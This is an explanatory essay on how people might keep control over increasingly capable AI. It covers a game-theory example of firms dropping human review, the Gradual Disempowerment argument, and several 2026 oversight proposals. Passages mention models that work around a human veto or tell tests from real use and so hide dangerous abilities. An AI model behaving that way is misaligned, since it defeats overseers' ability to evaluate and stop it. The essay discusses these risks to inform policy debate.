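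The best chess programs now have ratings roughly 800 points above the best human player's. Under the standard rating formula, someone 800 points behind can expect to score about 1% of the available points. This is a rough guide, because programs and people earn their ratings in separate competitions. Human-computer teams still compete seriously in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, but nearly all top-level games end in draws. A patient expert may occasionally still steer a program towards a position it evaluates wrongly, but in a fast game, a person who overrules the program will nearly always make things worse.

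If other work follows the same course as chess, people will improve on what machines can do alone only for a time. But chess players agree on what winning means and learn who has won within hours, and a chess program has no other goal. Goals are less settled in medicine and politics, where a patient may prefer a shorter life without a drug's side effects and voters disagree about what a budget is for. People might still have to choose the goal even if a machine could reach it better than any person.

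### Why two careful firms might both stop checking

Competition can end human review even when the review is worth having. Suppose two insurance firms each use AI to settle claims, pay people to check its decisions, and make $10 million a year in profit.

- A firm that drops review saves $3 million a year.
- If its rival keeps review, the firm can cut its prices and take $4 million of profit from the rival.
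- Each firm that drops review costs both firms $3 million, because its mistakes make customers distrust the whole trade.

These assumptions give the following annual profits, in millions of dollars:

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 3, B: 14 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A: 14, B: 3 | A: 7, B: 7 |

If B keeps review, A makes $14 million by dropping it and $10 million by keeping it. If B drops review, A makes $7 million by dropping it and $3 million by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and make $7 million each, though both would have preferred to keep review and make $10 million each.

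A fine of more than $4 million a year for dropping review would persuade both firms to keep it. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $8 million. Making each firm pay for all the damage it causes would not quite be enough, because a firm that dropped review would pay $6 million but gain $7 million from lower costs and extra business.

The example assumes that human review prevents costly mistakes. If the AI is so good that review adds only delay, the $3 million of damage disappears and both firms make $13 million without review. A law requiring review would then waste money. Competition can therefore remove a useful safeguard or a useless one, and outsiders may have trouble telling which has happened.

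Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a similar pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom among AI companies. In a later essay he says that a company can also start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to lead by example, which encourages others to race. The insurers could also compete on safety, but only if customers could tell which insurer really checked its claims.

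### How people could lose their say without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry from firms to whole societies. They argue that it could come true without any machine rebelling or anyone intending it.

Their argument starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and consent. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist and soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, and the coup collapsed. A government whose soldiers were machines would not face this risk unless someone had built them to refuse unlawful orders.

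AI then becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in one job after another. Each employer has a good reason to switch, as the two insurers did. The less people are needed, the less power they have to withhold anything that matters. Something partly similar already happens in some countries that depend on oil, where rulers can ignore taxpayers because their money comes from wells.

People could still vote, sue and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these deliberate controls would weaken too. Voters would learn about the world from machine-produced media, and officials would depend on machines to draft and interpret the laws. People who formally made a decision might understand little of what they were approving.

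Institutions would also stop correcting one another. People now use the state to restrain companies, and use newspapers and protest to restrain the state. If companies, government and culture all came to depend less on people at the same time, companies could use their wealth to change laws, and the new laws could make companies even richer. By the time most people noticed, they might have no institution left that they could use to reverse the change.

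AI companies' own work gives some support to the claim about substitution. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes from the letter. But spending on machines does not show that OpenAI needs its researchers less, and people at Google DeepMind still had to guide most code changes that autumn.

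Critics can reply that voters and owners would keep formal control. Even if nobody worked, citizens could vote to tax AI companies, and shareholders could dismiss the directors. Pensioners have great political influence in many countries without doing paid work. Norway has prospered from oil for decades and is still a democracy.

These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but neither precedent shows that a country would respect the votes of people whose work it did not need at all, which no country has yet had to do. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth, but it still needs most of its adults to work. Pensioners no longer work, but they have working children, and younger voters expect to draw pensions one day.

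Voting and property rights also matter only if courts, police and officials enforce them. If machines enforced them, these rights would depend on how the machines behaved and who could change their instructions. Machines that reliably followed the law might protect an election better than human officers, some of whom have staged coups. But if a small group could secretly change the machines' instructions, a coup would be much easier. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can build machines that follow the law and verify that they do.

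Capable machines could also strengthen human judgement. An AI adviser could read a 900-page bill for a voter, explain what it would cost her and warn her if it would weaken her right to appeal. Millions of people with such advisers might notice disempowerment early and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want researchers to develop AI that helps people take part in politics.

This could work if voters can tell good advice from bad, for example by comparing answers from rival suppliers' advisers. It would help less if companies and governments had much better advisers than ordinary people did. It is also uncertain whether people would keep learning. Jolakoski and colleagues built a mathematical model in which AI can either raise or lower human abilities. In one version, people's reasoning adds less and less to their knowledge as AI takes over, and past a certain point their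 ability has no stable level. The researchers derive this result from the model's assumptions and don't present it as evidence that this is happening.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing about the direction of automation's effects than about their size, since people may continue to want human teachers, priests and judges, and employers may find some jobs hard to automate.

Governments can't wait for certainty, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is especially awkward here because, while waiting for evidence, people might lose the influence they need to act on it.

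### Proposals for a minimum of human control

In the autumn of 2026, a prime minister, a company, a pope and the head of an AI laboratory each proposed a form of control that people should keep over machines. None of them asked for an outright ban on advanced AI.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

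The announcement of the Manchester Compact does not name anyone to enforce it. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards for discussion and has offered to evaluate companies' models, but it would need the companies' cooperation. G20 agreements usually have no legal force. The announcement also does not specify which systems the compact would cover, how quickly someone must be able to step in, or what would happen to a country that ignored it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific, in that it requires a stop button or something similar.

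No one can currently keep the promise that AI will do what people want, either. The AI Security Institute told Burnham in its letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. That makes it more important that people can notice trouble and step in, which would require them to understand the work well enough. The four guardrails do not call for companies or governments to train people for this.

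Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct covers only its own models. THE Journal reported in September 2026, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This is useful because a model that tries to get past every obstacle will also try to get past a human veto.

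Microsoft itself would enforce the code, by using it to train and test models. It had not started doing so by September, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. A company can rewrite its own code whenever a rival gains an advantage, as the two insurers might. A model that accepts shutdown is also of limited help if nobody in a customer's office knows when to shut it down, or if the office can't function without it.

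In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than machines, so it would not weaken as machines improved, unlike the case for chess teams.

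The pope has moral authority but cannot enforce his views, and he called for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice. His remarks leave unclear how much a person must do to oversee a decision. Sending someone to prison is plainly a decision about freedom. But a diagnosis can also determine whether a patient lives, and if a machine makes far fewer mistakes than doctors, requiring a doctor to settle every case could lead to more deaths. Letting a machine make the diagnosis while doctors and patients choose the treatment might satisfy both the pope and supporters of full reliance, though each would probably object to part of it.

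The most detailed of the four plans is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training it judged too risky. People could therefore still inspect a model and stop its successor.

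Federal officials would enforce the law, and Amodei would let states go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned, much as making the two insurers pay for all their damage was not quite enough.

Anthropic has started with a self-imposed wait of 14 days, which Amodei says could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes to require by law, perhaps because rivals do not have to wait at all.

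Amodei's plan has to define a "much stronger" model, and officials would need to decide what findings should extend the wait. The sixty-day wait is little use if the tests can't detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Because the plan is about how companies build AI, it would also do little to stop a hospital from losing its last doctors who can work without the technology.

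Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to serve themselves. Large AI companies can pay for auditors and withstand long delays more easily than a newcomer can, so a rule that slows every company may help those already ahead.

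The risk that Sacks describes is real, but it depends on how Congress writes the law. Rules that apply only to companies training the most powerful models would burden Anthropic heavily and exempt most small firms. Congress could also have officials with no stake in any AI company write the tests. Sacks would have a much stronger case if the law let the leading companies write the tests and choose the evaluators. Even then, Anthropic's interest in the plan would not determine whether a 60-day wait makes anyone safer.
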